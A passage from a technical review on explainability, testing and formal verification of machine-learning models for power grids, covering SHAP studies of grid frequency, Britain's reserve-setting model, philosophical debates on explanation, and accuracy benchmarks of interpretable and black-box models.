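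The power transfer distribution factor is engineers' standard measure of how much a line's flow changes when a generator produces one more megawatt. For the second generator and this line, it is −0.3613. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by its distance from its average, so the slope of the SHAP values should equal this factor. The generator was about 235 megawatts below the middle of its range, and −0.3613 × −235 is about 85, close to the attribution of 82.6. When Hamilton and colleagues fitted slopes to all the scenarios, they recovered the factors for every line to within 0.0001.

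The test shows that SHAP can recover a known relationship from a model that doesn't contain it as an explicit formula. But the test used two independent features and linear physics, which made the relationship easy to recover. An ordinary linear regression would have given the same factors directly. Hamilton and colleagues present the result as a first step and leave nonlinear problems to later work.

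Later studies have applied SHAP to more complex models, usually checking the results against what engineers expect. *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP* (2026) explains wind power forecasts and reports that the attributions largely agree with known physical relationships. *Learning a Non-linear Surrogate Model for Multistage Stochastic Transmission Planning* (2026) uses SHAP to check a fast model that approximates a slow planning calculation. The attributions show that higher wind output lowers the predicted cost of generation and higher load raises the predicted risk of cutting off customers.

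This check is worth making because a model that failed it would need repair. Passing is weaker evidence that the model is right, because engineers already expected these relationships, and the model may be wrong about one they have no expectations for.

### What researchers learned about Europe's grid frequency

The more ambitious claim is that attributions can teach engineers something new. The best-documented examples concern grid frequency, which stays at 50 hertz in Europe as long as generation matches demand. *Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI* (Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut, 2021) used data from 2015 to 2019 to model the frequency in continental Europe, the Nordic countries and Great Britain. The data included 66 features, such as prices, forecast errors and hourly changes in each type of generation. Gradient-boosted trees predicted four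 hourly measures of stability, including the largest deviation and how fast the frequency changed at the start of the hour.

Kruse and colleagues compared the share of variation explained by the model with the share explained by the average daily pattern. The model's share was 3.2 times as high in continental Europe, 6.9 times as high in the Nordic countries and 14.7 times as high in Britain. The British ratio is so large partly because the daily pattern explained little of the variation there. It must have explained less than 7%, since the model could not explain more than 100%.

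Unlike these scores, the attributions identified different possible causes of frequency changes to investigate in each region. In continental Europe, hourly changes in load mattered most. In the Nordic countries, errors in forecasts of load and generation dominated, and Kruse and colleagues suggest improving those forecasts. In Britain, wind and solar power were more important. Engineers can also read approximate thresholds from the dependence plots. In continental Europe, the effort needed to control the frequency barely responded to load changes between −7 and +25 gigawatts per hour, but rose steeply outside that range, especially when load fell quickly around midnight.

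When coal plants increased their output, the model predicted a faster rise in frequency in continental Europe but the opposite in Britain. Kruse and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly coal plants respond compared with other plants in each region. Coal is relatively fast on the continent, where much of the power comes from slower nuclear and lignite plants, and relatively slow in Britain. British gas plants did not fit this pattern, which they explain by the plants' role in balancing the grid, where output responds to the frequency instead of driving it. Both explanations are plausible but need a separate test, because the researchers arrived at them after seeing the results.

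A second study provided something closer to one. Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut (2021), in *Exploring deterministic frequency deviations with explainable AI*, examined the jumps in frequency that occur at the start of most hours. Generators sell power in hourly blocks and change their output abruptly on the hour, while demand changes smoothly. The standard physical model therefore predicts the jump from the hourly change in load:

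jump = a × (change in load).

The simple formula explained only 37% of the variation and got the average direction wrong in 5 of the 24 hours, while gradient-boosted trees explained 73%. The trees' attributions showed why the formula failed between 9 and 11 a.m. Demand was still rising, but solar power was rising faster, so hydroelectric plants had to cut their output, and the frequency jumped down instead of up. The attributions also showed a sharp effect at 22:00, when German wind farms shut down to protect bats and limit noise.

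Kruse and colleagues then revised the formula:

jump = a × (change in load − change in solar power) + b.

The new formula explained 63% of the variation and got the average direction right in every hour. Part of the improvement came from the constant b, which alone would have raised the old formula's score to 52%. SHAP could not have suggested adding it, because SHAP explains only departures from the average. But with the constant alone, the direction was still wrong in as many hours as before, and the solar term corrected it.

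This is probably the best evidence defenders of complex models have that attributions can produce knowledge. It also gives Rudin's side an argument, because a formula with two fitted numbers captured most of what the complex model could predict. A utility could use the complex model to find the missing term and then run the readable formula.

### A model that explained how instead of why

Attributions can also show that a model scores well for the wrong reason, as Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut found in *Secondary control activation analysed and predicted with explainable AI* (2021). They wanted to understand what makes Germany need secondary control reserve, the power that plants supply automatically within minutes to bring the grid frequency back to normal. They modelled its use with 85 features at 15-minute intervals.

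The version with all the features scored best, explaining up to 63% of the variation, and its attributions ranked the output of hydroelectric plants among the most important features. But the hydro plants were running because the grid had called on its reserve, so the model captured how Germany supplies reserve power, not why it needs it. Kruse and colleagues recognised this because hydro and gas plants made up 75% of the capacity approved to supply this reserve. When they removed the output of conventional plants from the features, the score fell to about 50%, but errors in the forecasts of load and renewable power became important, as one would expect of a real cause.

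This is the same kind of mistake as the one involving neutral cables in New York, but Kruse and colleagues found this one in a large model that nobody could read. That is good evidence against the view that only readable models allow such discoveries. In both cases, people also had to know the system well enough to recognise that something was wrong.

Kruse and colleagues first tested the models on 15-minute periods scattered at random through the data. When they used the last two months instead, the share of variation explained fell below 38% for the version with all the features and below 12% for the one without conventional plants. A third version, restricted to information available the day before, did no better than predicting the average. This may be because the rules of the German reserve market had changed during the period. A designer needs the second test to discover this weakness,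 because SHAP divides up a forecast in the same way whether or not the forecast is accurate.

### Finding missing context in a fault detector

In an example from research since 2025, attributions led to a better model. Jutte and Odyurt trained a neural network to recognise two faults in a small computer, a failed fan and a low supply voltage, from the electric current the computer drew. The network used 100 consecutive readings at a time and was right in 83.8% of cases.

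The attributions showed that the network relied mainly on the average level of the current. Errors tended to occur where that level's contribution dropped, and a plot of the data showed that the normal and failed-fan conditions overlapped in a narrow range of levels. Jutte and Odyurt suspected that a longer stretch of data would help the network tell them apart. Accuracy rose to 87.9% with 200 readings and to 92.3% with 400.

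A routine search over different lengths would probably have found the same improvement, but the attributions gave the designers a reason for it, which should make them more confident that it will hold on new data. But that reason came from six recordings from one device, so the demonstration is small.

### Setting Britain's reserves

A British project applied this approach to control-room planning. The country's grid operator, then National Grid ESO and now the National Energy System Operator (NESO), pays for spare capacity in case its forecasts are wrong. It used to revise the required amount twice a year. In 2021 it asked the Smith Institute, a mathematical consultancy, to build a model that would set the amount for each half-hour from forecasts of wind, demand and other conditions.

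Evans, Kalair and colleagues (2022) started with linear regression in *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, but chose a more complex model because the features interacted so strongly that a good linear model would have needed a lot of work on its inputs. Neural networks performed about as well as gradient-boosted trees but took far more computing. The paper does not discuss additive models with pairwise terms, which would have been a stronger alternative than linear regression because they can handle curved relationships and some interactions.

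SHAP was added because control-room engineers needed to see how the model arrived at each recommendation. On 2 June 2021, for example, the model recommended 3,995 megawatts of reserve for the half-hour starting at 18:30, compared with a baseline of 3,553. The forecast output of small wind farms, at about 30% of capacity, added 473 megawatts. The time of day subtracted 114, an expected change in wind speed added 93, and differences in wind speed across the country added 89. The remaining features subtracted about 99 in total. The old method divided the reserve among fixed categories such as wind and solar, whereas SHAP gives a figure for every feature. SHAP would also still work if the operator replaced the model.

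In tests, the model recommended too little reserve 0.43% of the time, compared with 2.66% for the old method. Evans and colleagues warn that these rates are not directly comparable, partly because the two methods defined the required reserve differently. A later version recommended 380 megawatts less upward reserve than the old method, according to National Grid ESO's *NIA Project Annual Progress Report Document* (2023). The control room had insisted on an explanation with every recommendation, and the dashboard showed SHAP values for single features or for groups such as wind and solar.

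National Grid ESO reports that the explanations were "well received by the control room engineers". It also says the engineers were often too busy for meetings, so the project relied on one colleague who worked a shift a week to collect their views. Their approval is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the explanations improved their decisions.

The project's last report, *Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Kalair, 2024), is more cautious about attributions. Kalair writes that nobody can isolate the exact influence of one feature, because the time of day, season and air temperature all carry information about sunshine. Kalair recommends asking how replacing one solar forecast with another would change the reserve and the risk. Designers can answer that by retraining the model and comparing the results, without dividing any forecast among the features.

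Kalair's tests also revealed a problem that a SHAP chart could not have shown. The designers aimed for the recommended upward reserve to fall short in 0.3% of half-hours, but on later data it fell short in about 0.6% with the model that forecasts six hours ahead and 1.1% with the one that runs the previous morning. Some of the savings may therefore come from accepting more risk than the operator intended.

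It is unclear how far the model has entered live use. NESO writes that it "has delivered savings of hundreds of megawatts" per period, but Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator* describes savings of over 300 megawatts as possible once the model is live. NESO was satisfied enough to fund a £700,000 follow-up project on regional reserves, which also called for explainable models. NESO's *Regional Reserve (DRS)* lists that project as complete, with an end date of January 2026.

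### Contributions, not causes

Careful defenders of SHAP say that an attribution divides the difference between a model's output and the baseline among the features, and does not show what would happen on the grid if someone changed a feature. In their study of frequency stability, Kruse and colleagues write that strong associations can suggest causes, but that engineers have to confirm those causes with their own knowledge or further experiments.

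Whitehouse and colleagues report that researchers favour the newer value function partly for its causal interpretation, since filling in the missing features at random amounts to setting the known ones by intervention. This intervention changes the model's inputs, not the system being modelled, though some of the technical literature can suggest otherwise. If an engineer types a lower temperature into a demand model, the forecast changes and SHAP can help explain by how much, but the weather and the number of heaters in use stay the same.

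In the overload example, operators had cut the load on past hot days, so a black box trained on the same records would probably also predict less risk at 38 °C. A faithful attribution would show temperature lowering the risk, which would be dangerous to treat as advice. A designer could notice the drop by plotting the SHAP values against temperature, as with the additive model's curve. But the black box has no single curve to edit, so the designer would have to correct the data, retrain the model and check that no combination of other features still produced the pattern.

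*A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (Chowdhury, Li and Wang, 2026) points out that SHAP values can also mislead analysts, who often assume that an attacker would most want to falsify the features with the largest values. A false reading of an influential feature may be easy to spot because it no longer fits the other measurements. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore calculate a second set of SHAP values for a model of how the measurements normally fit together, and look for features that have a large effect on the grid's settings but a small effect on that model.

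## The case for requiring tests and safety limits instead of explanations

Rudin and the defenders of SHAP agree that somebody should understand a model before a utility relies on it. A third group rejects that requirement. It argues that infrastructure is safe when engineers have good evidence of how a model behaves and have limited the damage it can do. On this view, explanations are unnecessary, and they are also insufficient because a model that people understand perfectly can still give a dangerous forecast.

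### The philosophical argument

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential version of this argument for medicine in 2019. Buijsman (2026) summarises and then disputes it in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. London argues that doctors often do not know why treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. When so little is known about causes, he argues, a careful test is better evidence than a plausible explanation. He concludes that hospitals should not give up accuracy to get explanations, because less accurate models harm patients through missed diseases and unnecessary tests.

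This conclusion applies only to fields "where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking". London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers understand causes well enough to use them to justify a design. Power grids contain both kinds of problem. Engineers know the equations that govern how power divides among lines, so they can reasonably expect an explanation to agree with those equations. They know much less about when a buried cable's insulation will fail, so London's argument is stronger there.

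London also disputes the lesson that Caruana and colleagues drew from the pneumonia case. London argues that the asthma prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who gets that care. London would approve each model only for the task it was tested on, much as regulators approve drugs for specific uses. This is a good rule, but a hospital can follow it only if it notices that the tested task differs from the intended one. In the pneumonia project, researchers noticed the difference only because they had rules they could read.

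In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan questions whether there is an important black-box problem. Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and examines the purposes explanations are supposed to serve. According to Buijsman, Krishnan holds that a model's reliability can justify relying on its output, and that people can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups. A water company could likewise check whether a leak detector misses more leaks in older districts, even if it does not know how the detector works.

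Durán and Jongsma, whom Buijsman also discusses, want more than a good test score. A system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a technical test, but they would not count it as reliable, because experts know that faces do not indicate criminality. The neutral-cable count in New York would fail for a similar reason. This standard brings back some of the demand for understanding, because applying it requires knowing which features a model relies on.

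Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He would ask a daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. One of his examples of a use that needs no explanation is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins argues that it cannot cause harm, because a case it misses is no worse than having no program. He acknowledges that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program detects one. Control-room operators could likewise come to assume there will be no outage unless a program warns of one.

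Robbins also argues that to judge an explanation, a person must know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and that people who already know this can write the rules by hand and do not need machine learning. He concludes that machine learning should not make decisions that require an explanation. This is stricter than Rudin's rule because it would exclude even learned models that people can read.

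The catch-22 is less convincing in engineering. Engineers know that cold weather raises demand, but they need data to learn that −5 °C adds 120 megawatts. They can also recognise a bad consideration without a complete list of good ones, as Con Edison's staff did with the neutral cables.

### Operating ranges, tests and uncertainty

An engineer who accepts the philosophical argument still has to produce the evidence. The first step is to define an operating range, the set of conditions in which the utility may use the model. For a demand forecast, it might include temperatures from −5 to 35 °C and the present mix of large customers. A small program checks each day's inputs and, if they fall outside the range, switches to a simpler method or alerts a person. On a night of −12 °C, the utility would not use the model's forecast, so the flat stretch in its temperature curve could do no harm. The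 program also has to check combinations of inputs, because high load and a line outage may each be familiar while the two together are new.

How much evidence the utility needs depends on the consequences of a failure. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide for utilities from Idaho National Laboratory, sorts uses of AI into four levels of consequence. The utility then chooses engineering, operational and governance controls to match the level. The guide's six principles of readiness include risk management, data and skilled staff, but not explainability.

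Overall accuracy is a poor test when one outcome is rare. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) trained a neural network to label the states of a small grid as safe or unsafe, and it was right in 99.8% of 1,500 test cases. But only 15 of those cases were safe, so a program that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 99.0%. The network labelled three of the 15 safe cases as unsafe. Designers therefore need to test rare conditions separately, using records of past emergencies or, where there are none, simulations.

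Passing every test is weak evidence that a model is reliable if there are few tests. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a designer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. Ten years of daily forecasts provide about 3,650 tests, so most would have to come from a simulator.

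The model should also give a calibrated measure of its uncertainty. Events that it rates as 10% likely should happen about 10% of the time. For a forecast in megawatts, the designer can hold back 1,000 past days from training and find the margin of error that the model stayed within on 950 of them. If that margin is 40 megawatts, a forecast of 1,100 becomes a range of 1,060 to 1,140. Such ranges should contain the actual value on about 95% of future days if those days resemble the past ones. But the ranges could be right on 95% of days overall and still be wrong on most of the cold ones, so the coldest days again need a separate check.

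The model should decline to answer when the uncertainty is too large. *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (Knuckey, 2026), an opinion column based largely on interviews with technology suppliers, lists the ability to say "I don't know" among four requirements for AI on the grid. Another is that operators can trace a suggestion back to the documents behind it, so these suppliers still want some form of explanation.

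### Protection that overrides the model

A protective relay measures the current on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when the current exceeds a set limit, whatever a model has recommended. Engineers can understand the relay and test it separately from the model. In effect, this approach requires the protection to be simple and readable instead of the model.

Other safeguards act earlier. A utility can run a model's switching plan through a physical simulation and reject it if any line would overload. It can also use interlocks, which block actions attempted in the wrong order. Knuckey describes a demonstration in which an AI system would not open a substation disconnector because a circuit breaker had to be opened first. The system had extracted this rule from the utility's written procedures, so no software engineer had to code it. Someone would still have to check that it had extracted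 every such rule correctly.

Relays mainly protect equipment, not customers' supply. A model that keeps pushing lines to their limits could contribute to a cascading blackout even if every relay works. Relays also can't correct a demand forecast that is too low. The closest equivalent safeguard for forecast errors is spare generating capacity, which the utility has to arrange in advance.

### Proving how a network behaves

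Formal verification proves mathematically that a model has a stated property for every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tested. It is possible for neural networks because many of them consist of neurons that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs. Each neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output of z. For any given combination of on and off neurons, the whole network reduces to a linear formula.

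Suppose a tiny network has one input, the load x as a share of its maximum, and computes the margin

m(x) = 0.5 − 2 max(0, x − 0.4) + max(0, x − 0.6).

It labels the grid safe when m is positive. An engineer can prove that it does so for every load up to 0.68 by checking only three ranges. Up to 0.4, both neurons are off and m is 0.5. Between 0.4 and 0.6, one neuron is on and m falls to 0.1. Above 0.6, both are on and m is 0.7 − x, which is still positive, at 0.02, when the load is 0.68.

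A network with 150 neurons could have up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of neurons being on or off. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis represented each neuron by linear inequalities and a yes-or-no variable for whether it was on, then had a solver search a region of inputs for the one with the smallest margin. If that margin is positive, no input in the region changes the label. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample. The solver avoids checking most combinations by using branch and bound, which is also used to find optimal decision trees.

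Their first network had three layers of 50 neurons and four inputs describing a grid with nine buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. One proof took about eight minutes. When they removed 80% of the network's connections, the same kind of proof took about two seconds, and accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 97.8%. For a grid with 162 buses and a network with four layers of 100 neurons, the solver found no answer within 50 minutes. After they removed connections in the same way, it took about half a minute.

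The smaller network also shows the limits of such a proof. The proof established that the network's thinned version labels the grid safe whenever none of the four inputs exceeds 32.7% of its range. But the corresponding limit for the grid was 31.7%, so the network labelled some unsafe states as safe. The proof was correct but covered only the network's behaviour, so finding this error required a comparison with the physics of the grid.

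### What a proof costs on a larger grid

Researchers have since applied verification to larger grids. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained neural networks to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's physical limits. The grids had between 57 and 793 buses, and each network had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons. The proofs covered every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values.

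They used α,β-CROWN, a verification program that encloses each neuron's output between straight lines and carries these bounds through the network. This is fast, but the result can be too pessimistic. In the tiny network, treating the two neurons separately for loads up to 0.68 would allow the first to output 0.28 while the second outputs 0. The margin could then appear as low as −0.06, although no single load produces both outputs. To reduce this error, the program splits the problem into smaller cases. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) attributes much of the program's speed to processing many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

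Giraud and colleagues also used the bounds during training, penalising a network when its worst possible violation was large. The table shows how far the voltages predicted for the 793-bus grid could exceed their limits, as a multiple of the nominal voltage.

| Training method | Worst violation in 5,000 tests | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| With a penalty for the worst case | 0.05 | 0.35 |

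The ordinary network did better in the tests, but the bound calculated for it, 53 times the nominal voltage, is not useful because it mainly reflects how loose the calculation was. The true worst case for the other network is between 0.05 and 0.35. Giraud and colleagues accept that 0.35 may be too high for use on a real grid, where operators usually keep voltages within 5% or 10% of nominal. They describe all operational constraints as verified, meaning that they calculated a bound for each one. They did not rule out every violation, but on the 57-bus grid they did rule out line overloads in the network's solutions.

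The penalty lengthened training for the 793-bus grid from about 20 hours to 28, and each search for a bound on that grid was limited to five minutes. Once trained, the neural network produced a solution about 60,000 times as fast as a conventional solver.

They also tested a design with a physics check, in which the network predicts only the generator settings and a conventional program calculates the resulting flows, so supply always matches demand. But the verifier cannot trace the calculation through that program, so the proof covers only the generator settings. On the 300-bus grid, some lines still exceeded their limits in the tests. The physics check also reduced the speed advantage to at most 140 times. However, this design's proved violations fell to almost nothing when the researchers narrowed the range of loads, so a utility could accept a smaller operating range in exchange for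 a stronger guarantee.

Recent work on stability makes other compromises. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses formal proofs for small power systems but only tests medium-sized ones, because the computation needed for a proof rises steeply with size. *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (2026), which covers railway power supplies, checks a mesh of points and adds a safety margin for the gaps. The margin depends on an estimate of how fast the neural network's output can change, and the guarantee fails if that estimate is too low. For example, if no state is more than 0.005 from a mesh point and the output changes by at most 20 per unit of distance, the output can rise by at most 0.1 above its value at the nearest mesh point.

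### What advocates of readable models reply

Tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought of, and they can have the same faults as the data they use. In the overload example, a test on historical records would favour the uncorrected model. Restricting the model to an operating range would not help either, because 38 °C is within the range of the data. The simulator runs that exposed the fault are also a test, but the designer needs a reason to run them, which in this case was the odd drop in the temperature curve.

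A proof has a similar weakness, because it covers only the property the engineers specified. Giraud and colleagues proved bounds on voltages, line flows and generator output, but not on how well the network's solution met the demand at each bus. On the 793-bus grid, training with the penalty made the network safer by the measures in the proof, but the average match for active power, the power that does useful work, fell to 84.9%, from 89.5% with ordinary training. The network's inputs also describe only demand, so the proof holds for only one layout of the grid.

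Defenders of testing can answer that readable models have the same problem. An engineer reading a curve also looks for faults that seem possible, and may overlook one that matches expectations. Once engineers know about a missing property, they can add it to the specification, and every later version of the model has to satisfy it.

A failed test shows that a model is wrong but not which part to repair. Retraining can partly solve this problem, because the designer does not need to know why the model failed. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added 1,152 counterexamples to the training data of their thinned nine-bus network and retrained it, which cut its errors on new cases from 2.2% to 0.5%. But this works only if the right answer to each counterexample is available, for example from a grid simulator, and retraining may create new errors elsewhere. An engineer who edits one curve in an interpretable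 model has a much better idea of what else will change.

Buijsman mainly objects that an accurate model does not guarantee good decisions. In one experiment he cites, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from an AI system that was 86% accurate. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without help, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system. Grote likewise argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem when it undermines decisions that clinicians and machines make together, or a model's ability to work in new settings.

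These are good reasons to test the operator and the model together, but they don't show that an explanation would help. Buijsman himself writes that current explanations of AI systems usually fall short of this goal. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu also note the criticism that post-hoc explanations merely rationalise an output.

### Where the positions can be combined

Buijsman proposes that people should be able to explain the final decision, even if they used a model that nobody can explain. Grid operators could do this. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis suggest using a neural network to screen many grid states quickly and sending only the critical ones for a full physical calculation. An operator who then reduces the flow on a line can justify that decision with the calculation alone.

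This arrangement protects against false alarms but not missed dangers, because a state the network wrongly labels safe never reaches the full calculation. In the hardest case tested, a 162-bus grid with uncertain supply and demand, the network labelled 609 of 13,944 unsafe states as safe, about 4%. Tests and proofs should therefore concentrate on that error, and the utility could also send a random sample of the "safe" states for full calculation.

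Readable models need tests and limits too. The small decision tree for grid control, for example, let a line exceed 1.2 times its limit. But readable models are much easier to verify. For an additive model without pairwise terms, an engineer can find the highest possible output over any set of separate feature ranges by adding up the highest point of each curve within its range. A designer who can use such a model gets an exact worst case in a fraction of a second, whereas Giraud and colleagues could only get bounds.

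## Does interpretability cost accuracy, and when is it feasible?

Engineers can read, verify and repair an interpretable model, but it may still be the wrong choice if it predicts worse than a black box. The loss in accuracy depends largely on the utility's data. On tables of measurements, good additive models are fairly close to boosted trees in accuracy, though the newest models are considerably more accurate than both. For photographs, fast sensor signals and text, usually only part of the calculation can be made interpretable.

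### Additive models against boosted trees

In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. They compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. To make the comparison fair, they searched for good settings for every model, which took 68,500 runs. Their finding contradicts the claim that an interpretable model must always lose accuracy, but it allows for a modest loss on average.

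Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) measured that average loss in *TabArena*. They picked 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 candidates and tested 16 models, including the explainable boosting machine. For most models they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, normally limiting each configuration to one hour. The explainable boosting machine sometimes ran past the limit, which helped it slightly. Each model's best version was a weighted average of several configurations.

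The benchmark ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A model rated 400 points above another should predict better on ten datasets out of eleven. The explainable boosting machine scored 1,292 and LightGBM, the best of the boosted-tree programs, scored 1,532, so LightGBM should predict better on about four datasets in five.

A model can win by a tiny margin, so Erickson and colleagues also calculated how far each model's error was from the lowest error any model achieved on the same data. On average, the lowest error was 14.4% below the explainable boosting machine's and 8.3% below LightGBM's. If the explainable boosting machine's typical error in a demand forecast were 20 megawatts, these averages would correspond to about 17.1 megawatts for the best model and 18.7 for LightGBM.

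The additive model in this ranking is an average of many fits, so it is harder to read than a single fit. For a numerical forecast, the average is still additive, and an engineer could draw one set of averaged curves, but averaging probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome makes the model slightly non-additive. A utility could use one tuned configuration instead and lose little, since the average shortfall rises only from 14.4% to 15.0%.

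*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the outcome was a number, the explainable boosting machine and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, consistently performed best. When the outcome was a yes or no, the ranking varied so much between datasets that Billa and colleagues could not predict the best method from the data's properties. If one interpretable method does badly on a fault-detection task, a designer therefore can't conclude that the others would too.

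### Tabular foundation models have widened the gap

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained once on a very large number of tables. A utility gives it past cases and a new one, and it predicts the new outcome without further training. In 2025 these models led only on small datasets. By September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top ten on the TabArena benchmark were all either foundation models with default settings or automated systems that combine many models.

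*TabAbax* (2026), a report on one of these models, reproduces the October 2026 TabArena leaderboard, which includes 99 methods. The table shows how much lower the best method's error was, on average, than that of four of the others.

| Method | All 51 datasets | 13 datasets with numerical outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 17.1% | 10.6% |
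| Explainable boosting machine | 20.6% | 16.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 33.8% | 38.7% |

By this measure, the additive model closes about four-fifths of the gap between linear regression and boosted trees. But Kumo-Tabular's Elo rating is about 700 points higher than the additive model's, so it should outperform it on about 98% of datasets. Rudin's condition that an interpretable model must perform as well as a black box is therefore harder to meet than it was in 2018. Boosted trees have fallen behind too, so a utility that gave up readability to use them has a weaker case for that choice.

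These rankings leave out much of what utilities do, including demand forecasting, many plant alarms and most security assessment, because Erickson and colleagues excluded time-ordered data, anomaly detection and simulated data. They also did no feature engineering, which they note could change the ranking. In New York, feature engineering mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

*Beyond IID* (2026) fills part of the gap with 142 datasets, some of them time-ordered or grouped. In grouped data, for example, all the readings from one pump stay together, so the model is tested on pumps that weren't in its training data. In June, foundation models matched or beat other methods on datasets of up to 100,000 rows, but trees and conventional neural networks led on grouped or large data. Ten years of hourly demand is about 88,000 rows, just within that range. By the autumn, newer foundation models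 led on average across all 142 datasets. *TabAbax* ranks 41 methods on these data, including linear models but no explainable boosting machine, so it can't show how much accuracy a utility would lose by using an additive model on time-ordered data.

### The gap on particular tasks

Results differ widely between tasks, which averages don't show. The next table gives six of the 2025 results from Erickson and colleagues. The first four tasks are measured by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen real event above a randomly chosen non-event. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The last two are measured by the typical size of the error, so lower is better.

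| Task | Additive model | Best boosted trees | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic hazard in coal mines (AUC) | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.783 |
| Contaminants in hazelnut spread, from microwave sensors (AUC) | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.992 |
| Risk on home-equity credit (AUC) | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Onset of diabetes (AUC) | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| Strength of concrete (megapascals) | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.12 |
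| Noise from an aerofoil (decibels) | 1.94 | 1.33 | 1.07 |

The additive model is about as accurate as the others on credit and diabetes, where the outcomes depend on many things nobody recorded. On the aerofoil data, its error is about 45% higher than that of the best boosted trees and 80% higher than the foundation model's. Aerofoil noise in a wind tunnel depends closely on a few measured quantities, and probably on combinations of more than two of them, which pairwise terms can't represent. Concrete fits this explanation less well, because its strength also depends on physical processes, yet the additive model is only 4% behind boosted trees.

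Results from the grid are similarly mixed. Kruse and colleagues' short formula for frequency jumps scored ten percentage points below boosted trees, while the small tree for grid topology matched a much larger random forest. For Britain's reserves, Evans and colleagues reported no result for an additive model with pairwise terms, so it is unclear whether the control room needed a black box.

### What a gap means in missed faults and false alarms

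The foundation model outperforms the additive model by 0.016 in both the coal-mine and the hazelnut task, but the practical consequences for a utility would be very different in the two cases.

Suppose a water company's model scores pumps 10,000 times a year, and 200 of those scores come shortly before a real fault. The company can tolerate alarms on 10% of the other 9,800 occasions, or 980 false alarms. Assume also that the scores of healthy and failing pumps follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres lie d standard deviations apart. Then

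AUC = Φ(d/√2) and share of faults caught = Φ(d − 1.28),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and 1.28 is the threshold that 10% of healthy pumps exceed. An AUC of 0.767 gives d = 1.03, so the model catches Φ(−0.25), or 40%, of the faults. The same calculation for the other scores gives the following results.

| | Scores as for coal mines | Scores as for hazelnut spread |
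|---|---|---|
| AUC, additive model and foundation model | 0.767 and 0.783 | 0.976 and 0.992 |
| Faults missed by each, out of 200 | 120 and 114 | 13 and 3 |
| Extra false alarms the additive model needs to catch as many faults | about 140 | about 1,480 |

In the first case, the additive model misses six more faults a year, but the difference may be due to chance, because the benchmark gives a margin of about 0.025 on each coal-mine score. Both models miss more than half of the faults, so better sensors would probably help the company more than a better algorithm. The second case gives a serious reason to consider a black box, because the additive model misses about four times as many faults, and matching the foundation model would take two and a half times as many alarms as the company can tolerate.

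The bell curves are a simplification, so a company with its own test data should count misses and false alarms directly. But the example shows why a rule such as "accept any loss below 0.02" would be a mistake.

### The Rashomon argument

The Rashomon effect, Rudin's reason for expecting simple models to do well on noisy problems, has a formal version. It starts with a class F of possible models and a loss L(f), the average penalty for model f's errors. If f* is the best model in the class, the Rashomon set is

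R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε },

or all the models whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the best. If this set takes up a large part of F, and simple models are spread throughout F, then some simple model is likely to be in the set. Vidal and Ferry write that the effect changes the question from which model is most accurate to which accurate model to choose. A utility could use the freedom to choose a model that is short, or one whose curves agree with physics.

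Noise enlarges the Rashomon set because it shrinks the differences between models. Suppose a model would be wrong in a share e of cases if outcomes followed strictly from the features, but chance reverses each outcome with probability ρ. The model's actual error rate is then

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

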